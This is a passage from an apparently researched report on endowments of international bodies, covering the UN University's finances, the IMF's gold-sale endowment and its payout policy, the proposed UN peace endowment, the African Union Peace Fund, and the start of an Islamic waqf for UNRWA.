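The fund lost value in 2018, and the university reported a deficit of $32.1 million on revenue of $58.4 million. In the United Nations' *Financial report and audited financial statements* (2019), the Board of Auditors attributed the deficit mainly to the fall in the endowment's market value and an unrealised exchange-rate loss of $12 million. The university's accounts include changes in the value of investments it has not sold, so a bad year in the markets can look like overspending. The money available to institutes changed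 much less, with endowment income falling 5%, from $29.0 million in 2018–2019 to $27.5 million in the next two years.

At the end of 2018 the university held $369 million in investments of all kinds, about three-quarters of its assets. The auditors reviewed the endowment as one of five main areas and found no significant errors in the university's records. Their main recommendations were to check the library for missing books, after a count found 691 gone, and to remove former staff from a computer system. The auditors also gave the 2024 accounts an unqualified opinion, accepting them without reservation.

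A clean audit does not show that the fund has kept its purchasing power. The endowment income assigned to the university's central offices and headquarters building implies that they have about $183 million of capital. If this includes all of Japan's $100 million, the money has grown much more slowly than prices. It would take about $600 million today to buy what $100 million bought in 1975. Even if Japan had paid the whole sum in 1985, the figure would be about $300 million. The university may have moved some of this capital to other institutes, and the present cap dates only from 1999, so the shortfall is not a fair measure of the cap.

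### The budget for 2026–2027

The university's budget for the two years is $118.3 million, or about $59 million a year. The overview of the same document gives $119.3 million, but the detailed figures add up to the lower total.

| Source of income, 2026–2027 | Millions of dollars | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Endowment | 35.9 | 30% |
| Core grants, mainly from host governments | 32.0 | 27% |
| Project grants | 30.5 | 26% |
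| Surplus from earlier years | 14.1 | 12% |
| Overhead charged to projects | 3.0 | 3% |
| Rent and other income | 2.8 | 2% |

An institute can spend core grants on salaries, offices or research as it chooses, while donors give project grants for a named purpose. Endowment income is as flexible as a core grant, so it is more useful than an equal sum for projects.

The 30% share overstates how much the university normally relies on its endowment, because the budget includes only outside money already secured, and further funding usually arrives later. In 2022–2023, the endowment supplied 21% of the university's total income of $157.1 million. By mid-2025, the university expected its outside income for 2024–2025 to exceed the original estimate by 56%.

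### Institutes with and without capital

In the university's early years, host governments gave generous sums to endow new institutes. Later hosts would commit only to operating grants for fixed periods. The university's central offices and nine of its institutes and programmes now have endowments, but some of these are very small. The Institute for Environment and Human Security in Bonn, for example, gets only 2% of its budget from its endowment.

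The institutes in Kuala Lumpur (global health), Macau (digital technology) and Caracas (training for biotechnology researchers) rely most on endowment income. The institutes in Bruges (cooperation between neighbouring states), Dresden (management of natural resources) and Richmond Hill, Canada (water) have no endowment income. The development economics institute in Helsinki has the largest endowment outside the central offices, about $59 million judging by its income, but it also raises large sums for projects.

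| Institute | Budget 2026–2027, in millions of dollars | Endowment | Core grants | Past surplus | Projects and other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caracas | 1.1 | 93% | 0 | 7% | 0 |
| Macau | 5.8 | 75% | 10% | 7% | 8% |
| Kuala Lumpur | 6.2 | 64% | 0 | 23% | 13% |
| Helsinki | 19.7 | 27% | 13% | 11% | 49% |
| Bruges | 3.1 | 0 | 75% | 7% | 18% |
| Dresden | 4.8 | 0 | 66% | 0 | 34% |
| Richmond Hill | 8.8 | 0 | 63% | 37% | 0 |

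The United Nations University considers its unendowed institutes more vulnerable to changes in donors' preferences and much harder to manage. Its council has therefore urged caution about opening new institutes unless the host provides a significant endowment.

The table supports this judgement. If every core grant stopped, the institutes in Kuala Lumpur and Caracas would lose nothing, Macau would lose a tenth of its budget and Helsinki about an eighth. Dresden would lose two-thirds, Bruges would lose three-quarters, and Richmond Hill would have only its savings.

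The unendowed institutes have recently fared better than this calculation suggests. Bruges spent $2.9 million in 2022–2023 and has a budget of $3.1 million for 2026–2027. Dresden's spending and budget for the same periods are both $4.8 million. Core grants to Richmond Hill are due to rise by 91% from the previous budget, to $5.6 million, because Canada has doubled its support.

Canada's increased support shows that a host country can be a better source of growth than an endowment, but it also makes the institute more dependent on Canada. The Richmond Hill institute is adding two posts to its existing five and using $3.2 million of past surpluses to start new work. By the end of 2027 it expects to have about $1.5 million in uncommitted surplus, enough for four months of planned spending. If Canada then returned to its earlier level of support, the institute would have to find another donor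 quickly or undo much of its expansion.

The institute attributes the increase partly to closer relations with the Canadian government, which included involving Canadian diplomats in its international work. This is a reasonable way to raise money and is not evidence of interference. However, an institute that depends on one government has to spend time keeping that government interested.

The Helsinki institute's endowment has offset little of the fall in its core grants, from $4.0 million in 2022–2023 to an expected $2.5 million in 2026–2027. The university links the latest reduction to negotiations with Finland's foreign ministry. Endowment income has risen by about $216,000 over the same period, roughly a seventh of the loss, and the spending rule provides no extra money when a grant disappears. The institute is covering part of the gap from past surpluses, and it will have 33 funded posts,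 down from 37. Its total budget is still rising because it has attracted more project money.

Rising staff costs are a problem for the endowed institutes. The Kuala Lumpur institute's endowment income is due to rise by 2.9% from the 2024–2025 budget, while its average cost per staff post is due to rise by 17%. It will have 11 funded posts instead of 13. Across the university, the cost per post is rising by 10% and endowment income by 1.3%. Changes in the mix of staff and in exchange rates may account for some of the difference, but a few more budgets like this would steadily reduce the number of researchers at an endowed institute, even though its income is secure.

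Because of its endowment, the Caracas programme does not have to rely on a host government with little money. It expects no core grant in 2026–2027, although Venezuela provides its premises. With endowment income of about $530,000 a year, it plans to support at least 15 advanced courses and 30 three-month research internships annually. It has no regular UN staff posts or confirmed project grants, and its budget is very small.

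A secure income might also make institutes less eager to raise money, but these seven provide little evidence of it. Helsinki, which has the most capital, also raises the most for projects. Richmond Hill has neither an endowment nor confirmed project money.

The university cannot easily use one institute's endowment to rescue another, because each institute's budget is a separate fund that has to balance. The rector may transfer up to 15% of the central offices' budget to the institutes, or about $4.1 million over two years. This is less than the combined core grants of Bruges and Dresden, so it could cover a temporary gap but not replace both hosts' funding.

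### The university during the UN's cash crisis

The American refusal to pay UN dues in 2025 did not directly affect the university, because it receives no assessed contributions. The endowment is only part of the reason. A body funded entirely by voluntary grants would also have been spared, as long as the United States was not a donor. The United States and China, the two largest contributors to the UN's regular budget, had almost nothing to withhold from the university. Its list of government contributions for 2025 includes a $5,000 gift from the United Kingdom but nothing from the United States, and the only Chinese contribution is $265,000 from Macau.

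Germany gave $8.9 million of the $27.7 million that the university received from governments, more than any other country. No episode at the university shows whether an endowment helps a body resist a large donor that wants to change its conduct. The university attributes falling grants to wider shifts in government priorities and aid budgets.

The endowment helped while other income was falling. The university's outside income fell by about a tenth, from $114.6 million in 2022–2023 to $102.6 million in 2024–2025, if its projection for the second half of 2025 was right. It budgeted for endowment income to rise 8% over the same period, from $32.9 million to $35.5 million.

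The planned growth in 2026–2027 comes mainly from governments. Excluding past surpluses, planned core income is $9.5 million higher than in the original 2024–2025 budget. Core grants account for $8.1 million of this increase and the endowment for less than $0.5 million. Most of the new grant money is from Germany and Canada.

The university also plans to spend $14.1 million of its reserves, built up from past surpluses, in 2026–2027. This would reduce its uncommitted surplus from nine months of core spending to four. It could withdraw the same amount in the next budget, but not again after that. Reserves let a body respond to a particular loss, which a fixed payout cannot do, and the university has relied on both.

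The cash crisis may still affect the university through its tenants. UN agencies and other organisations rent offices in the Tokyo headquarters, and the university expects $1.9 million in rent over the two years. It has warned that agencies short of money may take less space or leave.

The Secretary-General's UN80 reform programme could have larger effects. It aims to reduce duplication between UN bodies, and the university is helping to lead the part on training and research. Any structural changes would have political, legal and financial consequences for the university, and its budget makes no allowance for them. An endowed institute can keep paying its researchers when a donor leaves, but the UN can still reorganise it. The Secretary-General is also responsible for the endowment fund, although his fiduciary duty should prevent him from using its capital to support other UN bodies.

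### What founding donors obtained

Founding donors still influence where the university works. The capital Japan gave keeps the headquarters in Tokyo, and the headquarters, its building and the sustainability institute there are due to receive 40% of endowment income in 2026–2027. The institute for Africa's natural resources in Accra and the Caracas programme will together receive 6%. The university wants to do more in developing countries, but its income depends on decisions made decades ago by governments that could afford to give capital.

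They have also influenced what it studies, because each institute's statute and agreement with its host country set its subject. The newest example is an institute for artificial intelligence in Bologna. Italy has pledged $40 million to the endowment and €2.5 million a year towards running costs for the first ten years. In October 2025 the university confirmed that the institute would open in 2026.

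At a 4.5% payout, Italy's $40 million would provide $1.8 million a year. This is less than the yearly grant, so the institute will depend mainly on Italy's annual payments for its first decade. When those payments end, it will need a new grant or a budget less than half the size. Because the capital can permanently fund only a small institute, Italy keeps considerable influence over whether a larger one survives.

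The council's preference for endowed institutes has a similar drawback. It reduces the risk that a host will later withdraw support, but it favours governments that can pay tens of millions of dollars at the start. Algeria has made an initial contribution for an institute, but that institute is not yet among the university's 13. After a UN budget committee asked about the interest on this money, the university removed it from the 2024–2025 budget and is reinvesting it.

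Founding donors have no reserved seats on the university's council. The UN Secretary-General and the head of UNESCO, the UN's education and science agency, appoint the council's 12 ordinary members, who serve in a personal capacity, normally for six years. The council approves the budget and decides whether to open institutes, so a donor government has the most bargaining power before it signs the founding agreement.

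It is much harder to tell whether donors influence research findings. The United Nations University credits its funding with five decades of independent research, but it makes this claim in a promotional publication. A budget would not show whether an institute had avoided questions awkward for its host. Even a well-endowed institute needs visas, premises and legal privileges from the host, and these can matter as much as a grant.

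The rector's office also continues to engage with Japan, the university's host country, through regular briefings to the foreign ministry, lectures at Japanese universities and public events in Tokyo.

Despite Japan's early gift, the Tokyo sustainability institute still depends on the Japanese government of the day. Project grants make up 83% of its budget, and it expects significant cuts from its main donors, including Japan's education and environment ministries. Its project income is due to fall by $1.8 million from the previous budget. The central offices have given it $150,000 from their endowment income, about a twelfth of that loss.

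## The IMF's endowment from gold sales

The International Monetary Fund (IMF) funded its endowment by selling gold it already owned, so no government had to contribute new money. In early 2025 the endowment was worth about $10 billion, roughly 25 times as much as the Crop Trust's. However, the yearly payout covers only about 13% of the IMF's running costs, and the first payout came more than fourteen years after the last gold sale.

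### An income that depended on crises

The IMF lends to countries that have run short of foreign currency. Each member pays a subscription called a quota, which also largely determines its votes. The IMF lends this money and charges borrowers slightly more interest than it pays to the members that supplied it. Members paid no yearly dues, and for decades this margin paid for nearly everything the IMF did, including research, statistics and regular reviews of every member's economy.

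By 2006 few countries needed to borrow from the IMF. It expected its costs to exceed its income by more than $100 million in the financial year ending in April 2007, and by more than $365 million three years later, according to the Bretton Woods Project's *Experts call for end to PRGF* (2007). It had SDR 5.9 billion in reserves, but kept these mainly to absorb losses on loans. The SDR (special drawing right) is the IMF's unit of account. Its value is based on a basket of major currencies and was $1.36 at the end of April 2025.

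In May 2006 the IMF's managing director, Rodrigo de Rato, asked a committee to find a more durable source of income for the IMF. The committee's chairman was Andrew Crockett, a former head of the Bank for International Settlements, which funds itself from its banking profits. Its members included Alan Greenspan, the former head of the US Federal Reserve, and Jean-Claude Trichet and Zhou Xiaochuan, the heads of the European and Chinese central banks.

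The IMF published the committee's report in January 2007 (IMF 2007). The committee's main criticism was that the IMF's income rose and fell with the number of countries in trouble, so the IMF did well financially only when it had failed to prevent financial crises. The committee also thought it unfair for borrowers to pay for research and economic reviews that benefited every member.

### Why the committee chose gold

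A yearly levy on members, like the UN's assessed contributions, would have been the simplest remedy. The committee rejected it because national parliaments would have had to approve the payments, which might have threatened the independence of the IMF's advice. The IMF often tells governments that their budgets or exchange rates are unsound, and a government that disliked the advice could have delayed its payment.

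The committee also rejected a plan to pay members less interest on the money they supplied, calling it a concealed levy, and considered voluntary contributions too unpredictable. It opposed borrowing on the markets to invest at a higher return because it thought this too risky and outside the IMF's purpose. The Crop Trust took this approach a decade later with its German loan.

An endowment avoided these problems but needed capital. Governments could have made a single large contribution, although the committee was unsure that parliaments would agree. The IMF also had 3,217 tonnes of gold, which earned nothing. The committee proposed selling only the roughly 400 tonnes that the IMF had sold and bought back in 1999 and 2000 and now recorded separately in its accounts. Using only this gold set a natural limit on the sale, which mattered to central banks that held gold and did not want its price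 to fall.

The committee valued this gold at SDR 4.4 billion, based on a price of $500 an ounce. A real return of 3% would provide about SDR 130 million a year without reducing the endowment's purchasing power. The committee presented the endowment as part of a package. In April 2008 the IMF's Executive Board, whose 24 directors represent all the members, endorsed a new income model based on many of the committee's proposals. A 2023 IMF status report lists the model's main elements and what became of them.

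| Proposal in 2007 | Expected yearly income, in millions of SDRs | Later history |
|---|---|---|
| Invest part of members' quotas | 100–200 | Not among the main elements of the 2008 model |
| Sell gold to create an endowment | 130 | First payout in 2025, worth 147 |
| Recover the cost of running cheap loans to poor countries | 60 | Resumed in 2013, later suspended until 2031 |
| Invest the reserves less cautiously | 30 | Wider powers from 2011, new strategy in 2015 |
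| Charge members for advice and training | Modest | Not among the main elements of the 2008 model |

Suspending this reimbursement has become expensive for the IMF. Administering the concessional loans cost it an estimated SDR 108 million in the year to April 2025, nearly three-quarters of what the endowment paid out that year, and it chose not to recover this money from the trust that makes the loans.

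### The American veto and the role of Congress

The IMF needed approval both to sell the gold and to invest the proceeds more freely. For the sale, its Executive Board had to agree by a majority of 85% of the total voting power. To invest more freely, the IMF had to amend its founding treaty, the Articles of Agreement, which required the consent of three-fifths of the members with 85% of the votes. The United States had 16.77% of the votes, according to the IMF (2015), so the other members could not reach either threshold without US support.

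The Congressional Research Service's *International Monetary Fund (IMF) Gold Auctions* (1996) describes an earlier plan to sell 5 million ounces of gold to pay for poor countries' debt relief. The plan had the required 85% of the votes, but opposition from Germany, Switzerland and Italy delayed it indefinitely. The briefing also explains why governments can approve gold sales more easily than cash contributions. The IMF has legal title to the gold, so a sale costs the United States nothing and Congress does not have to appropriate money, but US law appeared to require Congress to authorise the American vote.

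Congress had opposed IMF gold sales before. In an interview on the IMF's website (2015), Crockett said that the committee had not designed its proposals around particular political objections.

Congress approved the plan in June 2009, during the financial crisis and fourteen months after the Executive Board had endorsed it. It put the authorisation in a supplementary spending act, along with an increase in the American quota. The law allowed the US Treasury to support the sale of up to 12,965,649 ounces (403.3 tonnes) and required it to consult congressional committees at least 30 days before the vote. The text is in *Title 22—Foreign Relations and Intercourse* of the US legal code, available online from govinfo.

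As a condition of approving the endowment, Congress also told the Treasury to seek at least $4 billion in IMF support for low-income countries within six years, a goal that had little to do with the IMF's running costs. In October 2012 and October 2013, the IMF distributed SDR 2.45 billion of its gold profits to members to help finance cheap loans to such countries. Congress was not solely responsible for this, because other members also had to support it.

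This leverage was greatest before the endowment existed. The Executive Board decides each year, by a majority of the votes cast, how to use the investment income. To shrink or close the account that holds the endowment, members need 70% of the total voting power, according to the IMF's *Rules and Regulations of the Investment Account* (2022). The United States can therefore neither block a payout nor remove the capital on its own. It remains the largest shareholder, though, and the endowment does not reduce its influence over the IMF's budget or lending.

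### From the gold sale to an invested fund

The IMF first sold gold directly to central banks and other official buyers, then sold the rest on the market. It finished in December 2010 with a profit of SDR 6.85 billion. The price of gold had risen so much that the profit alone was 56% higher than the committee's estimate of the gold's value.

The endowment received SDR 4.4 billion, the amount the committee had originally expected, and the remaining SDR 2.45 billion funded the distribution for poor countries. If the IMF had invested the whole profit, the endowment would have started more than 50 percent larger.

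| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| January 2007 | The Crockett committee reports |
| April 2008 | The Executive Board endorses the new income model |
| June 2009 | The US Congress authorises the sale and the treaty amendment |
| December 2010 | The IMF completes the gold sales |
| February 2011 | The amendment takes effect |
| January 2013 | The Board adopts new investment rules |
| 2018 | The IMF finishes investing the capital, and the Board adopts a payout policy |
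| April 2025 | The Board approves the first payout |

The IMF made its first payout fourteen years after the last gold sale. It took about two years to set rules for using its wider powers. It then invested the capital in stages, finishing in 2018, to avoid putting everything into the markets at a bad moment. For the remaining seven years, the Board chose to delay payouts, and it renewed that decision several times.

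Selling the gold also had an opportunity cost. Gold passed $4,000 an ounce in October 2025, and at that price the 403.3 tonnes would have been worth about $52 billion. Nobody could have counted on that price rise in 2009, however. Gold also earns no income, so the IMF would have had to keep selling its holdings to cover any costs with them.

### Investing without inside information

IMF staff see confidential information about members' finances. They may know that a government is about to devalue its currency or that its banks are weaker than investors believe. If the IMF traded on this knowledge, it would profit at the expense of other investors. Even a suspicion that it did so could make governments less willing to share information.

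The Crockett committee suggested either hiring outside firms to invest the money or setting up internal barriers between investment staff and everyone else. The IMF chose outside firms, and the rules it adopted in 2013 separated the responsibilities of the Board, the management and these firms. The rules also excluded some kinds of investment that could easily create the appearance of a conflict of interest, according to the IMF (2013).

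Under the current rules, the Board decides what share of the endowment goes into each type of asset. The managing director selects the outside managers, sets limits on risk and arranges for a custodian to hold the assets. The managers carry out the trades. The IMF may invest directly only in central bank deposits and in deposits or securities of the Bank for International Settlements, though it may temporarily manage other assets when it replaces an outside manager.

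| Type of asset | Share of the endowment |
|---|---|
| Shares in developed markets | 25% |
| Government bonds worldwide | 15% |
| Corporate bonds worldwide | 15% |
| US government bonds protected against inflation | 10% |
| Shares in emerging markets | 10% |
| Shares in infrastructure companies | 10% |
| Real estate investment trusts | 10% |
| Infrastructure debt | 5% |

The managers must invest nearly all of this passively, holding the securities in a market index rather than choosing among them. This makes it hard for an official who knows that a country is in difficulty to profit by having the endowment sell that country's bonds. The rules allow active management only for emerging-market shares. The IMF must also return the portfolio to its fixed proportions at least once a year, which leaves less room to bet on the direction of markets.

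This separation is incomplete because executive directors both discuss confidential reports on member countries and decide how much to invest in government bonds or emerging markets. They normally review the rules only every five years, so they would have trouble exploiting short-lived information. Secrecy also makes their decisions harder to check. When staff prepared the IMF's *Review of the Investment Account and Trust Assets Investment Strategy* for the Board in January 2022, they proposed not to publish it because it contained market-sensitive information.

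An AI verification body would have a similar problem investing in companies, because its inspectors might learn of a violation before shareholders did. Broad index funds would probably include some of the companies it inspected.

The IMF's portfolio is simpler than the Crop Trust's. It has no allocation to hedge funds and allows private-market investments only in infrastructure debt. Its target return is also lower, at 3% a year after inflation.

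### A fixed payout and a cushion

In April 2018 the Executive Board adopted a spending rule that sets the first payout in dollars, based on a cautious forecast of returns, and raises it each year in line with inflation. The Crop Trust and the United Nations University instead pay out a percentage of their funds' average value. The IMF's rule gives its budget the same purchasing power every year, which makes planning easier, but the endowment bears the full effect of market losses. If the payout started at 2% of the fund and the fund then lost 30% of its value, the same payout would be nearly 2.9% of what was left.

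To limit this risk, the IMF builds up a cushion of retained income. Let V be the fund's market value and C the money originally invested, adjusted for inflation since then. The cushion is

V − C

If V is $10 billion and C is $8.5 billion, the cushion is $1.5 billion, or 15% of the fund. A 15% fall in the markets would use up all of it. Inflation also reduces the cushion, because it raises C. If prices rose by 5% while the fund's value stayed the same, C would rise to $8.925 billion and the cushion would shrink to $1.075 billion.

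In 2018 staff suggested a cushion of 15%, enough to absorb a market loss they considered extreme. The policy also provided for suspending payouts when the fund was in danger of falling below C. Under the original design, the Board would have set a maximum payout as a share of the fund's current value. For example, a payout of 1.5% with a cushion of 5% gave a maximum of about 1.6%, because a 5% fall in the fund would raise the payout to 1.58% of the fund's value.

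In 2025 staff proposed a simpler test, under which they would recommend suspending payouts whenever the cushion became negative, that is, when V fell below C. The IMF would then have to reassess its cushion and expected returns before restarting payouts. Staff also proposed using actual US consumer prices to adjust the payout, as described in the IMF's *Review of the Fund's Income Position for FY 2025 and FY 2026* (2025).

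Suspending payouts protects the capital well but can disrupt the budget. The Crop Trust's payout would fall gradually after a market crash, while the IMF's could drop from its full amount to nothing in a single year. The IMF can accept this because it has other income, but a body that depended on its endowment for salaries could not.

### Why the Board kept postponing the payout

When the Board adopted the policy, it delayed the first payout by three years to let the cushion grow. In April 2021 it postponed the payout again because it was about to review the investment strategy. By April 2022 inflation and the market reaction to the war in Ukraine were rapidly reducing the cushion, and the Board postponed the payout by another year.

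The endowment did worse the following year. It lost 3.2%, or $378 million, between May 2022 and February 2023, while high inflation continued to raise the value that the IMF wanted to preserve. The cushion above that value shrank to 2% of the endowment. The 1.5% payout that the IMF assumed in its projections would have taken three-quarters of that cushion. Staff warned in the IMF's *Review of the Fund's Income Position for FY 2023 and FY 2024* (2023) that if payouts began then, the IMF would quite probably have to suspend them soon afterwards.

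Staff also pointed out that the delay would make little difference to the IMF's overall income. Lending had recovered after the 2008 financial crisis, and the IMF expected a surplus of SDR 1.7 billion from its operations that year. Staff described the option of using some of this money to rebuild the cushion and begin payouts at once. But the Board had not previously considered adding to the endowment, partly because forecasts of its returns had consistently been below the 3% target.

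In April 2023 the directors agreed to wait, according to the IMF's *Executive Board Minutes 23/32-3* (2024). They disagreed more about what borrowers were paying, and three directors' offices objected to leaving the lending margin unchanged at one percentage point. One of these directors, Luis Oscar Herrera, argued that surcharges, which are extra charges on countries with large or long-lasting loans, had become increasingly burdensome. He said they would provide 56% of projected lending income.

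The postponements delayed one of the reforms meant to reduce the IMF's dependence on these charges, though they did not directly increase the charges. In 2011 the Board had adopted a rule under which the lending margin would cover only the cost of lending and the build-up of reserves. Investment income was supposed to pay for most or all of the IMF's other work. Interest rates stayed close to zero for much of the next decade, and investments and other money on which the IMF paid no interest covered only about a tenth of its expenses on average. The IMF had to use an exception to the rule each time it set the margin, at least until 2023.

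Staff had assumed that payouts would begin in the year to April 2024, but that date passed as well.

### The first payouts

On 18 April 2025 the Executive Board approved a payout of $200 million, about 2% of the endowment's value, for the financial year ending on 30 April. By then the cushion had recovered, and staff thought the fund was reasonably likely to earn its 3% target over the long term.

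Staff tested the payout by simulating a range of future returns, assuming that the IMF withdrew $200 million a year and raised the amount with inflation. In the median result, the fund was worth 152% of C after fifteen years. A fund that started with a 2% payout and earned a real return of exactly 3% would grow by about 19% above inflation over that period, so the forecast must have included a substantial cushion at the start, returns above the target, or both. The forecast does not rule out future suspensions, because half of the simulated results were worse than the median.

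Market turbulence in April 2025 helped push the endowment's investment earnings for the year about SDR 80 million below forecast, according to the IMF's *The Fund's Income Position for FY 2025* (2025). A fall in the dollar caused a larger loss in the IMF's accounts, which it keeps in SDRs. That loss matters less for its budget because the IMF pays most of its costs in dollars and manages the endowment in dollars too.

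The Board approved a second payout on 28 April 2026 (IMF, *Review of the Fund's Income Position for FY 2026 and FY 2027-2028*, 2026). It was $208 million, or SDR 151 million (IMF, *The Fund's Income Position for FY 2026*, 2026). The payout rose 4% under a rule that ties it to US inflation.

The IMF's net administrative budget is $1.6 billion for the year to April 2027, so a payout of $208 million would cover 13% of it. To pay the whole budget at a 2% withdrawal rate, the IMF would need an endowment of about $80 billion. At 3%, the full target return, it would need more than $53 billion.

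### Where the money still comes from

The IMF's operational income in the year to April 2025 was SDR 3.4 billion, most of it from borrowers.

| Source of income, year to April 2025 | Millions of SDRs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Lending | 2,163 | 64% |
| Investment of reserves | 924 | 27% |
| Endowment | 147 | 4% |
| Benefit from money on which the IMF pays no interest | 137 | 4% |
| Reimbursements | 18 | 1% |

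Surcharges alone raised SDR 1.2 billion, eight times as much as the endowment. The Board had reduced the lending margin from one percentage point to 0.6 in October 2024, before the endowment had paid out anything.

The first payout let the IMF leave another SDR 147 million in its reserves, but it did not increase the money available for the IMF's expenses that year. The Articles let the IMF spend investment income on its running costs only up to the amount of those costs. Its expenses after reimbursements were SDR 1,071 million, and it took exactly that amount from the endowment and its invested reserves combined. The reserves had earned SDR 1,284 million, enough to cover those expenses without the endowment.

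On these figures the IMF no longer needed lending to pay its staff. But it had built up much of its reserves from past lending, and the returns on those reserves are unreliable. It keeps most of this money in bonds, which lost SDR 222 million in the year to April 2022. It expected to transfer nothing from them to its budget the following year, so lending had to cover the gap.

The endowment was originally meant to help the IMF through periods with few borrowers, and there has been no such period since 2008. In 2023, when outstanding loans averaged about SDR 94 billion, staff estimated how the IMF's finances would look by 2033 if loans fell to SDR 20 billion. With interest rates at 3.5% and an endowment payout of 2%, the IMF would nearly break even, falling short by SDR 15 million a year. With interest rates at 3% and a payout of 1.5%, the endowment would provide SDR 107 million, and the IMF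 would still be short by SDR 236 million.

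## Endowments to replace a large donor at the African Union, UNRWA and the WHO

Few international bodies own anything like the IMF's gold, so most have to ask donors for capital. The African Union (AU), the UN's agency for Palestinian refugees (UNRWA) and the World Health Organization (WHO) all considered endowments because they depended heavily on foreign or dominant donors. Only the AU is known to have raised a substantial sum, and it took eight years to raise $400 million.

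### The UN peace endowment of 1992

In 1991 the outgoing UN Secretary-General, Javier Pérez de Cuéllar, proposed a UN Peace Endowment Fund with an initial target of $1 billion. His successor, Boutros Boutros-Ghali, broadly endorsed the plan in *An Agenda for Peace* (1992). The capital would have come from member states' assessed contributions and from donations by governments, companies and individuals. Once the fund reached its target, its returns would have paid the initial costs of new peacekeeping missions.

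Both men were trying to deal with unpaid dues, so under the plan governments already behind on their payments would have received a further bill. Boutros-Ghali's own recommendations were more modest. He asked for a revolving reserve of $50 million to advance money to new missions, to be repaid when members paid. He also wanted the General Assembly to release a third of each mission's estimated cost as soon as the Security Council approved the mission.

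The reserve was much cheaper. At a 4% payout, a $1 billion endowment would provide $40 million a year, while a $50 million reserve could advance slightly more than that. But like any cash reserve, the $50 million reserve would work only if members eventually paid.

Francesco Mezzalama (1993) called the endowment "worthy of being pursued" in *Note on An Agenda for Peace*. He worked for the UN's Joint Inspection Unit, which reviews how UN bodies spend their money. He suggested that developed countries pay for the endowment through a small, one-off rise in income tax, or that all 180 member states issue special stamps and give the UN the revenue. Neither method would have drawn on existing government budgets, from which the UN already had trouble collecting its dues.

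The UN never created the endowment, and it still bills its members for peacekeeping. It did start to fill the smaller reserve, under a plan that drew on surpluses from earlier missions. Pérez de Cuéllar had also proposed letting the UN keep its unspent money, but members did not adopt even a limited version until June 2026.

### The African Union Peace Fund

The AU, which has 55 member states, runs and authorises peace operations that foreign partners largely pay for. The European Union has long been the biggest partner. In July 2016 Africa's heads of state decided to endow the AU's Peace Fund, which had existed since 1993, with $400 million from their own countries. According to the African Union, they expected to reach the full amount in 2021.

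The money was supposed to come from a 0.2% levy on eligible imports, which the heads of state adopted to finance the whole AU budget. A country with $10 billion of eligible imports a year would collect $20 million. In principle, this would give the AU a steady income that did not compete with schools and hospitals for money in each year's national budget. But every government had to introduce the levy itself, and most did not. Sixteen countries were applying it in 2018 and 17 by 2025, according to *African Union's financing envoy calls for financing sovereignty* (2026) by Amani Africa, a research organisation in Addis Ababa that follows the AU.

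Governments almost filled the fund anyway, though slowly. By mid-2024 it had raised $398 million, 98% of it from member states, according to Daily Maverick's *The African Union's quest for peace* (2025). Only 34 of the 55 members had contributed, and about half of those must have paid without applying the levy. Inflation also made the $400 million target easier to reach, since US prices rose by about 30% between 2016 and 2024, which cut the target's real value by nearly a quarter.

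#### Who runs the fund

The AU designed a board of trustees with one member from each of its five regions and two from international partners, so foreign donors are represented but don't have a majority. A secretariat handles the fund's day-to-day running with outside fund managers, and a separate group evaluates its work. The fund also has an executive management committee and a high representative, Donald Kaberuka, who deals with member governments.

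This is an elaborate structure for a fund of $400 million, and the AU took a long time to complete it. The bodies held their first joint retreat in 2026, ten years after the heads of state set the target. Dagmawit Moges, the director of the secretariat, said they could hold the retreat because the governing structure was now complete, according to the broadcaster Channel Africa.

The trustees are not fully separate from the officials who spend the money. The deputy head of the AU Commission, the AU's executive arm, co-chaired the board's April 2026 meeting, and the Commission's peace and security department is one of the fund's main users.

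#### What the fund has paid for

The heads of state set three purposes for the fund: mediation and preventive diplomacy, the AU's own capacity to work on peace and security, and peace operations. The trustees limit spending each year. For 2026 they kept a ceiling of $15 million for the peace and security department's programmes and a reserve for sudden crises, according to the African Union's *Strengthening the AU Peace Fund's operational capacity and strategic focus* (2025). If the ceiling covers both uses, it is about 3.75% of the fund, close to the share the Crop Trust allows itself to spend.

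The AU says the $19 million it spent in 2023 and 2024 came from interest. By February 2026, it had spent a total of $39 million over two and a half years, and the balance was about $400 million, according to the African Union's *AU Peace Fund Board of Trustees Reviews Financial Status* (2026).

The fund appears to have kept very little of what it has earned. If it had received all of the $398 million by mid-2024, its returns up to February 2026 were at most about $41 million, and any later contributions would make that figure lower. The AU had spent nearly all of that. The trustees want returns above inflation, but spending at this rate leaves little to protect the fund's purchasing power. The figures are rounded and may include unpaid pledges, so the true position could be somewhat better.

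#### Continued dependence on foreign partners

The fund has done little to reduce the AU's reliance on European and other foreign money for peace operations. The AU's 2025 budget included $52.9 million for these operations, and Amani Africa notes that international partners were to provide all of it. In 2015 the AU set a goal of paying a quarter of the cost from its members' own contributions. For 2025 that would be $13.2 million, or nearly all of the Peace Fund's $15 million, which the AU plans to use for other purposes.

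In May 2026 Amani Africa described the AU's mission in Somalia as facing a nearly existential financial crisis. The AU then had $400 million in the bank and in investments. It could have rescued the mission by spending capital, but that would have reduced its income for every later crisis. Any endowed body can face this choice, and it is hardest for one whose work involves emergencies.

An expert panel and the AU's champion for institutional reform have proposed raising the target to $1 billion. At 3.75% that would provide $37.5 million a year, about 70% of what partners were due to pay for peace operations in 2025. The AU says its Executive Council of member states' ministers has endorsed the new target, while Amani Africa reports that members showed little enthusiasm for it. Both can be true, because endorsing a target does not oblige any government to pay. The heads of state told foreign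 and finance ministers to meet by November 2026 to discuss how to finance both the AU and the fund.

### An Islamic endowment for UNRWA

UNRWA runs schools and clinics and provides relief for Palestinian refugees in Gaza, the West Bank, Jordan, Lebanon and Syria. It relies mainly on voluntary contributions. Until 2018 the United States gave about $350 million a year, roughly a quarter of the agency's budget, according to Daily Sabah's *Turkey pledges $10 million more to UN's Palestine refugee agency* (2019). The first Trump administration then cut off the funding.

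The UN Secretary-General had already suggested an endowment in 2017. The Organisation of Islamic Cooperation (OIC), an association of 57 states, announced the plan in May 2018, and by December its experts were discussing a draft statute. That month, its secretary-general warned that the American decision threatened health and education services for more than 5 million refugees (OIC (2018)). The OIC's foreign ministers approved the fund on 2 March 2019 (UNRWA, *The organization of Islamic Cooperation approves Waqf fund to support Palestine refugees* (2019)).

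#### How a waqf works

The OIC chose a waqf, the traditional endowment in Islamic law. A donor permanently gives up an asset such as land, a building, shares or cash. The managers preserve this asset, called the corpus, and spend only the income on a charitable purpose (University of Exeter, *Diversification and Development of Funding Sources*, 2022). The purpose is normally fixed from the start. Islamic law forbids interest, so a waqf cannot hold ordinary bonds and relies on assets such as property, shares and Islamic securities.

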